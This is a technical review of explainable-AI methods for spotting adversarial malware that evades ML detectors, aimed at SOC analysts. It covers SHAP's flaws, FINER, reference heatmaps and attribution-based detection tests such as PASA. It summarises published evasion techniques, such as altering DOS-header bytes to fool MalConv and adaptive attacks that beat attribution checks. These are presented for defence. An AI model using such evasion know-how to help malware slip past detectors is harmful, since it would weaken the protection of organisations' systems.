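The hunter starts with the verdict and the score. If the software converts raw scores into probabilities in the usual way, the screen shows a 7% chance of malware, so this file would not have entered a queue for borderline cases. The hunter also needs the raw score to check the sum later.

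The analyst next compares the explanation with the indicators. The features that count most towards "benign" are menu text and icons, which have no bearing on whether a program is safe. This mismatch is only a weak sign of an attack, because detectors often rely on such features. In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) had 72 novices and 38 experts classify 20 Windows files in an online game. Each report started blank, and players spent points to reveal any of 15 kinds of evidence. People mostly chose records of what the program did when it ran. The two machine-learning models trained for comparison often relied on the file's contents instead, and its resources, such as icons and menus, were the most useful evidence for them. People ranked resources last and almost never looked at them. An analyst who treated icons as a sign of attack whenever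 they ranked highest would constantly raise false alarms with these models.

The hunter learns more by asking whether indicators were present but outweighed. A converter might reasonably start at every login to look for updates, but it has no obvious reason to delete backups. The baseline and the three positive items come to

$$-0.5 + 1.6 + 1.1 + 0.7 = 2.9$$

which is well above the threshold. The file passed only because menus, icons and the like outweighed a command that deletes backups. In a nonlinear detector the indicators might count for less without the menus around them, so the hunter could strip the menus and icons from a copy and score it again.

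Then the hunter checks whether the list adds up to the score. The five negative items total −4.6, so the baseline and the whole list come to −1.7. The real score is −2.6, so features not on the list account for the other −0.9. A gap like this is normal when a detector has thousands of features, but it's still worth having the software show the rest, grouped by part of the file, in case the attacker made many small additions.

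An analyst can judge these numbers by comparing them with the usual profile of other PDF converters. If menu text typically contributes −0.3 in those programs, −1.4 is unusual. If it contributes about −1.4 in all of them, the menus no longer look suspicious, but the command that deletes backups still does.

None of this proves that the program is malicious. For that, the hunter needs evidence that the detector did not use. This detector never ran the file, so running it in a sandbox would provide some. If the program deletes the backups there, that shows it is malicious, whatever the attributions were. If it does nothing, the result is less clear. *Neurlux* (2019) reports that sandbox records of identical programs could differ considerably, depending on the sandbox and how long the program ran. Phishing pages pose a similar problem. *PhishLumos* (2025) found that automated scanners often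 failed to retrieve the phishing content at addresses that human analysts had verified. The experts in Aonzo and colleagues' game looked at many more kinds of evidence when a file was harmless, because they had to rule out every sign of bad intent.

Few files will get this much attention. Aonzo and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional analysts often classified a file in under 30 seconds. With so little time, the best use of the explanation is probably to look for outweighed indicators, because the analyst only has to glance at the positive attributions and doesn't have to decide how much icons should count.

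### From features to parts of a program

An analyst can't judge the share of spaces, one row of the converter's list, in this way, and the same is usually true of other byte frequencies. In a real detector, most rows can be like that. He et al. show an Android app that a neural network classified as malware with 100% confidence after reading its 28,245 opcodes, the elementary instructions of its code. The ten opcodes that LIME ranked as most important were scattered through the sequence and gave no idea of what the app did.

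Relabelling the features can't always fix this, because an attribution can't recover information the detector discarded. If a detector keeps only a count of each byte value, no explanation can point back to the code those bytes came from. FINER is therefore designed mainly for detectors that keep the program's elements, such as opcodes, in order.

With such a detector, an expert first chooses a unit that analysts can judge. For malware this is usually a function, a block of code that does one job, and a standard tool finds where each function begins and ends. FINER then explains the verdict in these units. With LIME and SHAP, it replaces whole functions with material from benign programs and observes how the score changes. With gradient methods, it adds up the sizes of the attributions inside each function $c$:

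$$A_c=\sum_{i\in c}|\phi_i|$$

FINER runs several methods and combines their results. A method counts for more if replacing its top-ranked functions lowers the malware score further.

It also retrains the detector with altered examples. It labels malware as benign when the highlighted functions are removed, but as malicious when other functions are changed instead. He et al. compare the second kind of example to hiding malicious code inside a harmless program, which is close to what an attacker does by adding harmless features. The retraining might therefore make evasion harder, but they assumed there was no attacker and left that question to future work.

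The results are good when the detector's verdict is malicious. He and colleagues used three malware samples, totalling 13 files, in which experts had marked the malicious functions. They measured the chance that a method ranks a malicious function above a harmless one. FINER averaged about 0.90 over the 13 files, against 0.78 for DeepReflect, an earlier tool. In one file that steals passwords, FINER's top two functions contained the main logic for decrypting and copying the passwords. In another file, the only malicious function out of 107 ranked 11th, so a top-ten list would have missed it.

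Even so, a short list covers only part of what drives the score. For the Windows detector, replacing the top 25 functions lowered the malware score by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering it by 0.51 required replacing 350 functions.

Five experienced malware analysts all thought that highlighted functions would be more useful than highlighted opcodes. They analysed some samples themselves, taking about 26 minutes per sample, and then compared the explanations from FINER and DeepReflect. They preferred FINER's every time and rated it 4 out of 5 on average. They estimated, without a timed comparison, that it could save more than 70% of the manual work in some cases. They also wanted to see how the highlighted functions connected to one another.

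An analyst facing evasion would need a different version of FINER, one that explains benign verdicts and keeps the signs of the attributions. Under the formula above, a function with attributions of +0.6 and −0.6 gets 1.2, the same as a function with two attributions of +0.6 towards "malicious". Adding the signed values gives 0 for the first and 1.2 for the second. To understand a missed attack, the analyst needs to know which parts of the program lowered the score, and the sum of absolute values doesn't show this.

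Language models can now describe code directly in terms of behaviour. *Malaika* (2026) compares the tool of that name with Claude Code on a sample of Android spyware. Both correctly reported eight behaviours, but Claude Code also reported nine false ones and Malaika three. Most of Claude Code's errors were misreadings of something real in the code, such as taking light obfuscation for an encrypted channel. These tools report what a file can do, not why a detector passed it, so their output, like a sandbox's, is evidence from outside the detector.

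### Reference heatmaps for malware families

In *Through the Static*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) built profiles of usual explanations for neural networks that sort pictures of malware files into families, like the one that UPX packing misled. They computed a heatmap of 7 by 7 cells for each file, then averaged the heatmaps within each family. An analyst can compare a new file's heatmap with the family average to see whether the network relied on the usual parts of the picture.

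In the researchers' example, one network assigned a file from the WBNA family to the wrong family, and its heatmap highlighted very different areas from the WBNA average. The comparison led the researchers to the file's code section, where someone had changed much of the code typical of the family and an unusual pattern had misled the network. But the researchers knew the true family when they chose which average to use, while an analyst in a SOC would have only the network's answer. A single example also can't show how often correctly classified files differ from their family's average, and without knowing that, an analyst can't tell how much a difference means.

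Each profile also applies to only one model. Two of the networks identified the AntiFW family mainly from the upper part of the picture, while a third was also accurate but used other areas. A team would therefore have to rebuild its profiles whenever it replaced or retrained the detector. For two closely related Swizzor families, the averages had no clear hotspots and looked almost the same.

A good match doesn't mean that the network's decision was well founded, either. For the Elkern family, the average heatmap highlighted the file header and the resources, where Brosolo and colleagues found text showing that the program was written in the programming language Delphi. That may help to tell Elkern from other malware, but many harmless programs are written in Delphi too.

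A team would need profiles of benign files to catch evasion, and Brosolo and colleagues did not build any. A single profile averaged over everything from games to printer drivers would probably be too general to use. A profile of PDF converters alone would be more specific, but the analyst would have to choose it based on what the file appears to be, which the attacker controls.

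## Why attributions look irrelevant when nobody is attacking

Attackers cause only some of the odd explanations that an analyst sees. Others can appear because the detector has learned a shortcut, the attribution is faulty, or the detector is using sound evidence that people rarely look at. The more often odd explanations appear without an attack, the less an analyst can conclude from any one of them.

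### Accidents of the training data

A detector learns whatever separates malicious examples from benign ones, including differences that have nothing to do with harm, which researchers call artefacts.

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang looked for artefacts. They ran six experiments, each with 8,792 Windows programs. Half were packed malware and half were benign, and the share of benign programs that were packed rose from none in the first experiment to all in the last. For each mix, they trained five neural networks, all at least 90% accurate. They then used a tool called TRUSTEE to fit a small decision tree that imitated each network, and treated the tree's most important features as the ones the network relied on. With help from security experts, they located these features in the files, byte by byte.

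When none of the benign programs were packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV". These four bytes are machine instructions that happen to be readable as text, and they are typical of programs built with Microsoft's compiler. They appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign programs and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones, because packing compresses or encrypts the code. An analyst who saw "QQSV" at the top of the explanation for a benign verdict would probably not know what to make of it, even though no attacker was involved.

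Adding packed benign programs made this clue less useful, and the networks relied instead on byte sequences from digital certificates. In the experiment where 40% of the benign programs were packed, one such sequence appeared in 63% of the benign programs and 4% of the malicious ones. Certificate bytes still ranked highest when every program was packed. Across the experiments, Mohammed and Zhang judged that 85% to 90% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behaviour. A tree ensemble trained on the same programs relied on the same kinds of feature. On the older EMBER dataset, a single feature often accounted for all the importance. In one run it was a measure of how random the bytes were, and in another it was whether the program used a particular Windows function for drawing on the screen.

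The 85% to 90% figure describes the networks as a whole, not the share of files whose explanations would look odd. Some of these features are also more relevant than they look. Aonzo and colleagues report that people and models both treat a valid signature as important. If the software displayed "contains a digital certificate" instead of six unreadable bytes, many analysts would accept it as a reason for a benign verdict. They would still have to check the certificate, because the bytes show only that one is there.

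A detector can even rely on parts of a file that the computer ignores. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) used integrated gradients to explain MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Every Windows program starts with a DOS header, a leftover from an older operating system. Modern Windows needs only the letters MZ at the start of it and a number giving the position of the real header. In the paper's example of malware, MalConv also gave weight to other bytes in the DOS header, some towards "malicious" and some towards "benign". When the researchers added up the attributions for each part of the file, the headers that describe the file to Windows had a larger effect than the program's code, though the code's effect was also large.

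The researchers then tried to evade MalConv by changing only the DOS header, except for the two values that Windows needs. That left 58 bytes to change, and 52 of 60 malicious programs got past the network. Attributions would be a poor way to catch this attack. The DOS header would probably stand out in the altered programs, but it also stands out in malware that nobody has disguised. Checking the bytes themselves would be easier, since they are normally the same in every Windows program.

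Warnecke and colleagues found artefacts in the data behind all four of the security systems they studied. For example, a detector of malicious PDFs gave weight to the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document. For Android apps, the explanations looked more sensible when the verdict was malicious than when it was benign. The top features for malicious apps included the permission to send text messages and calls that read information about the phone, which fit what experts know about such malware. The top features for benign apps were generic, such as the touchscreen. Analysts looking for evasion read benign verdicts, so even when nobody is attacking, they will probably see more explanations that look irrelevant than analysts handling alerts do.

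### Credit for the wrong feature

An explanation can also look odd when the detector used sensible evidence. Computing a Shapley value requires the detector's score when only some of a file's features are known, but the detector can't score a file without all of them. SHAP has two main ways to handle this. Conditional SHAP averages the score over files that share the known features. Interventional SHAP keeps the known features and fills in the rest from other files, whether or not the combination makes sense.

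Both can mislead, as Mohseni, Raff and Gaur prove in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* The simplest case has two features, how random a program's bytes are and whether the program is packed. The detector uses only the first. It gives a score of 0.9 if the bytes are very random and 0.1 if they aren't, and half of all programs fall into each group, so the average score is 0.5. In this example, every packed program has very random bytes and no unpacked program does, so each feature determines the other.

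For a packed program, conditional SHAP starts from the average score of 0.5. Conditioning on either feature raises the expected score to 0.9, and adding the other feature leaves it at 0.9.

| Order | Change from randomness | Change from packed flag |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness, then flag | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Flag, then randomness | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

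The unused flag gets half the credit. With $m$ features that all reveal one another, only the one that comes first in an ordering changes the expected score. Each has a $1/m$ chance of coming first, so each gets

$$\phi=\frac{s-\bar{s}}{m}$$

where $s$ is the program's score and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. With ten such features, the one that the detector actually uses gets 0.04 instead of 0.4. It could drop off a top-ten list, below features that had much less influence on the verdict.

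The features don't have to be perfect duplicates. If a detector uses only feature $B$, and an unused feature $R$ has the value $r$, conditional SHAP gives $R$

$$\phi_R=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(E[s\mid R=r]-E[s]\bigr)$$

The unused feature's attribution is half the difference between the average score of files that share its value $r$ and the average score of all files. Suppose the feature records which compiler built the program. If programs from that compiler average 0.7 and all programs average 0.5, the compiler's attribution is +0.1. In another collection with the same overall average, programs from that compiler might average 0.3, making the attribution −0.1. So if a colleague updates the reference data, an analyst may see the compiler change from a reason for suspicion to a reason for trust, although neither the file nor the detector has changed.

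Interventional SHAP would give the unused compiler an attribution of exactly zero, because swapping it never changes the score. But the method relies on the detector's scores for files that could not exist, such as one with the byte frequencies of a packed program and the readable strings of an unpacked one. The training data contained nothing like these files, so their scores may be more or less arbitrary. Mohseni and colleagues prove that such mixtures differ from real files whenever groups of features depend on one another, and show that this dependence exists in three malware datasets. They did not measure how much the impossible files distort the attributions, which depends on the detector.

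One experiment tested how duplicate features affect attributions by adding an exact copy of each of 20 features to the 2018 version of the EMBER dataset. With the tree-based learner LightGBM, the total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% that the formula predicts. Adding up to 100 copies did not shrink the originals' share much further, and the average loss was about 45%. With XGBoost, another tree-based learner, the average loss was 38%, but some groups of features lost over 80% of their attribution and others gained. The detectors' accuracy did not change.

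These results fit the two-feature formula well, but SHAP may not be their only cause. The researchers describe the detectors as fixed, yet they explain the results partly by how each learner chooses among duplicates when it builds its trees. If some trees did use the copies, the copies deserved some of the credit. Either way, the practical problem for an analyst is that two equally accurate detectors can produce quite different explanations because of how someone set up the feature table.

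Benign verdicts are also a problem for methods that switch features off and measure how the verdict changes. Turning off a few suspicious features can make malware look benign, but turning off features of a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues found that, in one Android dataset, only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their altered copies classified as malicious. When too few copies switch, the method has little data for estimating how much each feature matters. SHAP gave every feature of one benign app a score of zero.

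### Different methods, different lists

If attributions reflected only what a detector did, different methods would rank similar features highest. Bhusal and colleagues compared eight methods on a neural network that detects malicious PDFs with 99.6% accuracy, and listed the ten features that each method ranked highest for a set of malicious files. Occlusion, one of these methods, replaces a feature with a baseline value and records how much the output changes. These are the top three features for six of the methods.

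| Method | Highest-ranked features |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Difference in stream counts, amount of JavaScript, length of the shortest object |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | Average, last and first position of images |
| LIME | Amount of JavaScript, length of the shortest object, capital letters in the keywords |
| SHAP | Last image position, first end-of-file marker, first image position |
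| Occlusion | Time zone of the creation date, creation time, number of cross-reference markers |

The top-ten lists from LIME and occlusion shared no features. Attacks in PDFs often use JavaScript, but features that count it appeared in only two of the eight lists. A security expert the researchers interviewed would have trusted only the methods that ranked image positions first, so a list that looks odd to one specialist may look fine to another.

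Even the same explanation method can give different results in different studies. Warnecke and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a similar network, trained on the same collection of PDFs, and found JavaScript counts among the top features. This made sense, because 88% of the malicious documents contained JavaScript and only about 6% of the benign ones did. The counts are missing from Bhusal and colleagues' list for the same method. Warnecke and colleagues had converted the features to yes-or-no values, which may explain some of the difference.

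Explanation methods can also disagree about whether a feature is suspicious. In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) applied five methods to one Android app that a random forest had classified as malware. The permission to read text messages got an attribution of +0.011 from LIME, +0.255 from LEMNA (a method designed for security data) and −0.085 from SHAP. SHAP's negative value counts against the malicious verdict. An attack can also reverse an indicator's sign, as when a backup schedule makes bulk encryption look harmless. An analyst who saw only SHAP's list couldn't tell whether the negative sign came from the choice of method or from an attack.

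Across ten datasets, the average overlap between the five methods' lists stayed below 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical. The lists differ partly because two of the methods produce if-then rules, which can mention features that the app doesn't have.

Fan and colleagues also checked whether explanations stay similar after a trivial change to the detector. They trained random forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees, which performed almost identically. LIME's and SHAP's feature lists were mostly stable, often with an overlap of around 0.85, but LEMNA's overlap averaged below 0.4. One of the rule-based methods explained an app's malware family partly by the absence of a text-sending function when the forest had 99 trees, and partly by its presence when the forest had 100.

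LIME and SHAP did much worse in a different test. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method several times on the same file and neural network. For one Android detector, two runs of SHAP shared only about a quarter of their top ten features on average. For a detector that reads apps as long sequences of instructions, two runs shared less than 1% of their top 50. LIME and SHAP both rely on random alterations, so the result depends on which ones the software tries. Integrated gradients, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the same list every time.

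Running the explanation again is an easy first check when the features look odd. If the odd features disappear, they were probably noise from the method. If they remain, the analyst could try a different method, but agreement between methods may be weak evidence that the explanation is right. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT produced the same ten features in the same order for the PDF detector, but the two methods are closely related and may well share mistakes.

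A better check is to remove the listed features and see whether the score changes. Warnecke and colleagues used this check to compare explanation methods. On their PDF detector, removing the top 25 features eliminated the original predictions when gradient-based methods chose the features, but not when LIME, SHAP or LEMNA did. An explanation is suspect if the score hardly changes. A large change shows that the detector depended on those features, but the analyst still has to work out whether they are an artefact, an attacker's additions or good evidence.

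### Evidence that people rarely look at

Good evidence can look irrelevant to an analyst because people and models judge programs by different features. In the online game run by Aonzo and colleagues, people relied mostly on a program's behaviour, while the two models relied mostly on its contents, especially resources such as icons. Experts and novices both favoured network traffic, the processes a program started and the files it touched.

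The models did about as well as the experts. In the study by Aonzo and colleagues, experts classified 16 of the 20 files correctly on average, while one model got 17 right and the other 16. Both models misclassified two of the same files, which were not among the hardest for people. The models could see all the evidence at once except antivirus results, whereas the experts had to spend points to see each kind and typically used less than a third of it.

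The researchers also gave the models only the evidence that experts had chosen for each file, and the models did worse than random guessing. The experts did well with the same evidence, so they hadn't chosen badly. The models had been trained on full reports, and these were mostly empty. Still, the result shows how little the models depended on the evidence that was enough for an expert.

One reason for the difference is that records of a program's behaviour are often missing, so a model learns to rely on features that are always present. The file's contents can also be more revealing than people assume. Attackers often hide extra programs, decoy documents and settings among a file's resources, and Aonzo and colleagues advise analysts to always check the resources. When an explanation ranks resources first, the analyst's expectations may need correcting. However, the researchers ranked the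 models' features with SHAP, so the doubts about credit described above apply to the exact order.

A study of network alerts measures more directly how often explanations differ from what analysts expect. For *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) worked with the SOC at Tallinn University of Technology. They trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, and it classified 99.6% of the test alerts correctly. The SOC's analysts named the five features they considered most useful for this task, including the rule that had triggered the alert, how often that rule fired each day and how similar the alert was to others.

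The researchers counted how many of these five features appeared among the top five in each explanation. DeepLIFT included 3.4 of them on average, LIME 2.6, SHAP 2.4 and integrated gradients 1.7. Kalakoti and colleagues see this as strong agreement between the analysts and the explanations. But roughly a third to two thirds of the top places went to features the analysts had not named, even though the detector was almost always right.

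They also measured the share of total attribution that went to the analysts' features, which averaged between 59% and 78%. These figures are hard to interpret because positive and negative attributions cancel in the total, so the share can become very large when the total is close to zero. For DeepLIFT, the standard deviation was 25, although the share is supposed to lie between 0 and 1.

The analysts gave a single list of relevant features for all alerts, and they might well accept others in a particular case, so counting every feature outside the list as a mismatch would exaggerate the problem. Still, a SOC that treated every mismatch as a possible attack would investigate most of its alerts.

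### From a mismatch to the chance of evasion

How much a mismatch should worry an analyst depends on how common mismatches are in files not designed to evade detection and how common evasion is among the files under review. None of the studies above measured how often analysts see a mismatch in evasive and non-evasive files, so the rates in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a mismatch appears in 80% of evasive files and 5% of non-evasive ones. One team reviews 10,000 randomly chosen files judged benign, 10 of which are evasive. Another reviews 1,000 files on which two detectors disagree, 50 of which are evasive.

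| | Random benign verdicts | Files on which detectors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Evasive files | 10 | 50 |
| Evasive files with a mismatch | 8 | 40 |
| Honest files with a mismatch | 499.5 | 47.5 |
| Chance that a mismatch means evasion | 8 / 507.5 = 1.6% | 40 / 87.5 = 46% |

The explanation is equally informative in both cases, since a mismatch multiplies the odds of evasion by 80/5 = 16. But the first team starts from odds of 1 to 999 and the second from 1 to 19, so the first would investigate about 63 files with a mismatch for every evasive one it found, and the second about two. In the second team's review, about 912 files would show no mismatch, and 10 of those (1.1%) would still be evasive.

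The result is much more sensitive to the rate in honest files than to the rate in evasive ones.

| Mismatch in evasive files | Mismatch in honest files | Random benign verdicts | Files on which detectors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 1.6% | 46% |
| 100% | 5% | 2.0% | 51% |
| 80% | 1% | 7.4% | 81% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.4% | 17% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.2% | 8% |

Even if every evasive file produced a mismatch, the first team's chance would rise only to 2.0%. Cutting the mismatch rate in non-evasive files from 5% to 1% would instead raise it to 7.4%. But 5% may already be too low for the detectors described above, especially if analysts count any unfamiliar feature as a mismatch. The rate could also be higher for files on which detectors disagree, because many of them are unusual.

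A team can lower the rate of ordinary mismatches by learning what causes them. Many share a cause, such as a compiler's traces or a certificate's bytes, so analysts could identify it once and stop treating it as suspicious. If four fifths of the ordinary mismatches came from known artefacts, the remaining rate would be 1%. But the improvement in the table assumes that evasive files would still stand out, and attackers can use the same artefacts. A team that had learned to ignore MalConv's attributions to the DOS header would also ignore them in the 52 programs that evaded the network through changes to that header.

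## Automatic tests on attributions, and attackers who expect them

A program that checks attributions could avoid two of the problems described so far. It can examine every benign verdict instead of the few that reach an analyst, and use thousands of attributions instead of the top ten. Even a fairly weak test might help if analysts used it to choose which benign verdicts to review.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In these experiments, an attack changes a picture's pixels very slightly so that the classifier mistakes, say, a car for a cat, and the test has to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones. Good results on pictures are only indirect evidence about evasion, because a malicious program must still run after it is altered, a constraint that pictures don't have.

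Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random altered input as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But AUC reflects performance at every possible alarm threshold, and a SOC can use only those that cause very few false alarms, so the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate is more informative.

### A second classifier for SHAP values

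The most direct design is a second classifier trained to recognize the attributions of altered inputs. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) built one for image classifiers in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*. They computed SHAP values for the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer, which respond to larger patterns than single pixels. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this layer had 64 neurons, each with one SHAP value per class, giving a signature of 640 numbers.

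Fidel and colleagues reasoned that a small change to a picture can disrupt fragile patterns but leaves sturdier ones in place. When one attack made the network classify a car as a cat, the signature had parts typical of cars and parts typical of cats. They trained the second classifier on about 19,500 unaltered and 10,100 altered photographs. Its AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The AUCs were almost the same on types of attack left out of its training.

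So attributions do contain a signal that a program can use, at least for pictures, but the signal may not come from the explanation itself. The second-to-last layer feeds directly into the output, so by the formula for linear detectors, a neuron's SHAP value for a raw score is roughly the difference between its activity and its average activity, times a fixed weight. A test that used the neurons' activity directly might therefore do almost as well. The SHAP test could warn an analyst that something was wrong with a verdict but couldn't identify the problem, and the analyst couldn't do much with 640 values for unnamed neurons.

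The second classifier also needs examples of attacks. Fidel and colleagues suggest a growing library of signatures, like the ones antivirus companies keep. A SOC would probably have to generate many of the examples itself, because it rarely knows which of the files it missed were designed to evade detection.

### How widely the attributions are spread

A simpler test reduces all the attributions to a single number. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used the leave-one-out method, in which a pixel's attribution is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the software sets that pixel to zero. These attributions varied more widely in altered pictures. The test measures this spread with the interquartile range, which is the distance between the values one quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list of attributions. An unusually large range suggests an attack.

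This worked for pictures the network only just got wrong, but not for ones it got wrong with high confidence. Yang and colleagues therefore computed the same range for neurons in the middle layers, where they expected some uncertainty to remain, and trained a logistic regression to combine the results. The table shows the combined test's results on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that makes the network misclassify the picture, while FGSM takes one large step along the gradient.

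| Attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| Carlini–Wagner with varying confidence | 0.840 | 25% | 42% | 59% |
| FGSM, after training on FGSM | 0.997 | 82% | 99% | 99% |
| FGSM, after training on Carlini–Wagner | 0.796 | 4% | 14% | 37% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the test transfers between attacks. It did for some attacks, but in the last row, despite a respectable AUC of 0.796, the test caught only 4% of the altered pictures at a 1% false alarm rate. Flagging 1% of all pictures at random would have caught 1% of the altered ones.

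If such rates held for files, even the weaker ones could help a SOC. For the team that reviews 10,000 random benign verdicts, 10 of which are evasions, a test that caught 86% of the evasions at a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 108 files, 8 or 9 of them evasive. A test that caught 25% at the same false alarm rate would flag about 102 files, 2 or 3 of them evasive. A random sample of 100 files would contain an average of 0.1 evasive files.

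Bhusal and colleagues, in their survey of explanations in security, tried the same idea without a second classifier by setting a threshold on the spread of plain gradients. One measure of spread they used was the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the attributions from their own median. On CIFAR-10, 99.63% of the images this test flagged had been altered (precision), and it caught 93.50% of the altered images (recall). Precision would be lower in a SOC because attacks are rarer there.

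The threshold and its direction also depended on the dataset. Bhusal and colleagues flagged MNIST digits with a deviation above 0.011 but CIFAR-10 photographs with a deviation below 0.75, so a team couldn't copy the rule from one dataset to another. With integrated gradients instead of plain gradients, altered and unaltered pictures showed no statistically significant difference in deviation.

The researchers also showed two security experts heatmaps for an unaltered and an altered picture. One expert saw little difference. The other noticed that the coloured pixels were concentrated in the unaltered picture's heatmap and scattered in the altered one's. Two people are too few to support a conclusion, but a difference that a program can measure may be hard for a person to see.

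These measures have a more basic problem with files, where most attributions can be zero. Suppose the toy detector from earlier checks 1,000 properties instead of a few dozen. At least 961 of the attributions are then zero in the original malware and in all three evasive versions. The interquartile range and the median absolute deviation are zero in all four, so a threshold on either would miss all three attacks. Yang and colleagues also tried the standard deviation, which reacts to a few large values. In the toy example it would rise from 0.085 to 0.102 in Case 1, with four strong additions, but only to 0.087 in Case 3, with 36 weak ones. Detectors like Drebin would have the same problem, because most of their features are absent from any one app.

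### Testing the reaction to noise

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, present a test with results on both pictures and network traffic. PASA adds a little random noise to every feature of an input and measures how much the classifier's raw scores and the integrated-gradients attributions change. If $x$ is the input, $\tilde{x}$ the noisy copy and $z_k$ the raw score for class $k$, the two statistics are

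$$\delta_1=\sum_k\bigl|z_k(\tilde{x})-z_k(x)\bigr| \qquad \delta_2=\sum_i\bigl|\phi_i(\tilde{x})-\phi_i(x)\bigr|$$

PASA flags the input if either number falls outside limits learned from 5,000 unaltered inputs. The idea is that an attack pushes an input into a region unlike the training data, where the classifier reacts differently to noise. The difference again depends on the data, as the classifier reacted more strongly to noise in altered digits than in unaltered ones, but less strongly in altered photographs.

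PASA's limits come from unaltered inputs alone, but known attacks still influenced the test because the researchers chose the noise level that best separated altered from unaltered inputs in a validation set.

On images, PASA's average AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and the classifier. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, PASA caught 82.2% of altered images when the classifier was ResNet but only 6.8% when it was VGG.

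The results on network traffic look much better. Bhusal and colleagues trained a neural network that separated attacks from normal connections with 99.04% accuracy, then altered records in five ways to fool it. PASA's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for a version of Yang and colleagues' spread test that used only integrated gradients at the input.

However, Bhusal and colleagues changed the feature values directly, without generating any traffic, and they warn that real traffic may be unable to produce the altered records. For instance, a record's average packet length could exceed its maximum. Some of PASA's success may come from spotting such records, which a simple consistency check could do without attributions. The researchers also report only AUCs for this dataset, so the number of false alarms a SOC would face is unknown.

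It is also unclear how much the attributions add to the scores. For a network with a single layer, Bhusal and colleagues derive that the change in attributions is proportional to the change in the output, so the two statistics largely measure the same thing. In deeper networks, the results varied by model and dataset. On CIFAR-10, the scores alone did better than the attributions alone for VGG, while for ResNet the attributions alone did almost as well as both together. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, using both was clearly better than using either alone.

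For a linear detector, neither statistic helps. Adding noise $\epsilon_i$ to feature $i$ changes its attribution by $w_i\epsilon_i$ whatever the file contains, so the same noise has the same effect on malware, its evasive version and a harmless program. Noise also makes little sense for yes-or-no features, since a program either has the feature or doesn't. PASA is better suited to neural networks with numerical features, such as packet lengths and connection times.

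Speed shouldn't be an obstacle for these detectors. PASA took about 0.016 seconds per picture on an ordinary graphics card, or a little over four hours for a million pictures.

### When the attacker knows about the test

Researchers have found inputs that mislead both a classifier and its explanation. An adaptive attacker, who plans for a team's attribution checks, may therefore be much harder for those checks to detect.

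When Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA against an attacker who expected it, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.98 to 0.69, and the classifier still misclassified every picture. Four other tests, including one that measures the spread of attributions, scored between 0.35 and 0.59 on the same pictures. The extra work raised the attacker's average time per picture from 0.07 to 28 seconds. That delay hardly matters to a malware author who needs one file, though it does to someone who needs millions of altered inputs.

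Additive attributions give the defender one small guarantee. If an attacker moves the score by some amount, the attributions must change by at least that amount in total:

$$\sum_i\bigl|\phi_i^{\text{after}}-\phi_i^{\text{before}}\bigr|\;\ge\;\bigl|f_{\text{after}}-f_{\text{before}}\bigr|$$

The toy malware has to lose at least 3.0 points, and its attributions changed by 3.6, 3.5 and 3.6 in the three cases. Bhusal and colleagues think this property helps explain why integrated gradients were hard to manipulate. Even in the adaptive attack, the attribution maps overlapped by only 43% with those of the original pictures. But a SOC doesn't have the original file to compare with and can't tell from the guarantee which features will change. An attacker could also spread the change across hundreds of features.

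Plain gradients have no such guarantee, and Bhusal and colleagues report that they are easier to manipulate. Unfortunately, thresholds on spread worked with plain gradients but not with integrated gradients.

Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks on the SHAP signatures to future work. They point out that such attacks are difficult to test because SHAP values aren't differentiable, so an attacker can't simply follow their gradient. That may slow real attackers down too, but other techniques may still work.

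### Combining methods and stabilising explanations

If an attacker can control one attribution method, a natural defence is to use several. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of over 50 papers, gives an example of a picture altered to change the heatmap from one method. The average over several methods was harder to change.

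Suppose three methods, adjusted to the same scale, give a program's menu text attributions of −1.4, −1.2 and −1.0, for an average of −1.2. If an attacker gets the first method to return zero, the average is still −0.73, and an analyst would probably still see menu text near the top of the list. If the attack also works on the other two methods, averaging offers no protection, so the methods have to differ in how they work. Averaging integrated gradients with DeepLIFT might add little, since the two gave identical top-ten lists for the PDF detector described earlier.

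A team could also treat disagreement between the methods as an alarm, but it would first have to learn how much disagreement is normal for each type of file, because dissimilar methods often disagree without any attack. Two tests, X-ensemble and ExAD, learn this through training. As Bhusal and colleagues describe them, they train on the attributions that several methods give to altered and unaltered pictures, so they need examples of attacks, as the SHAP signatures do.

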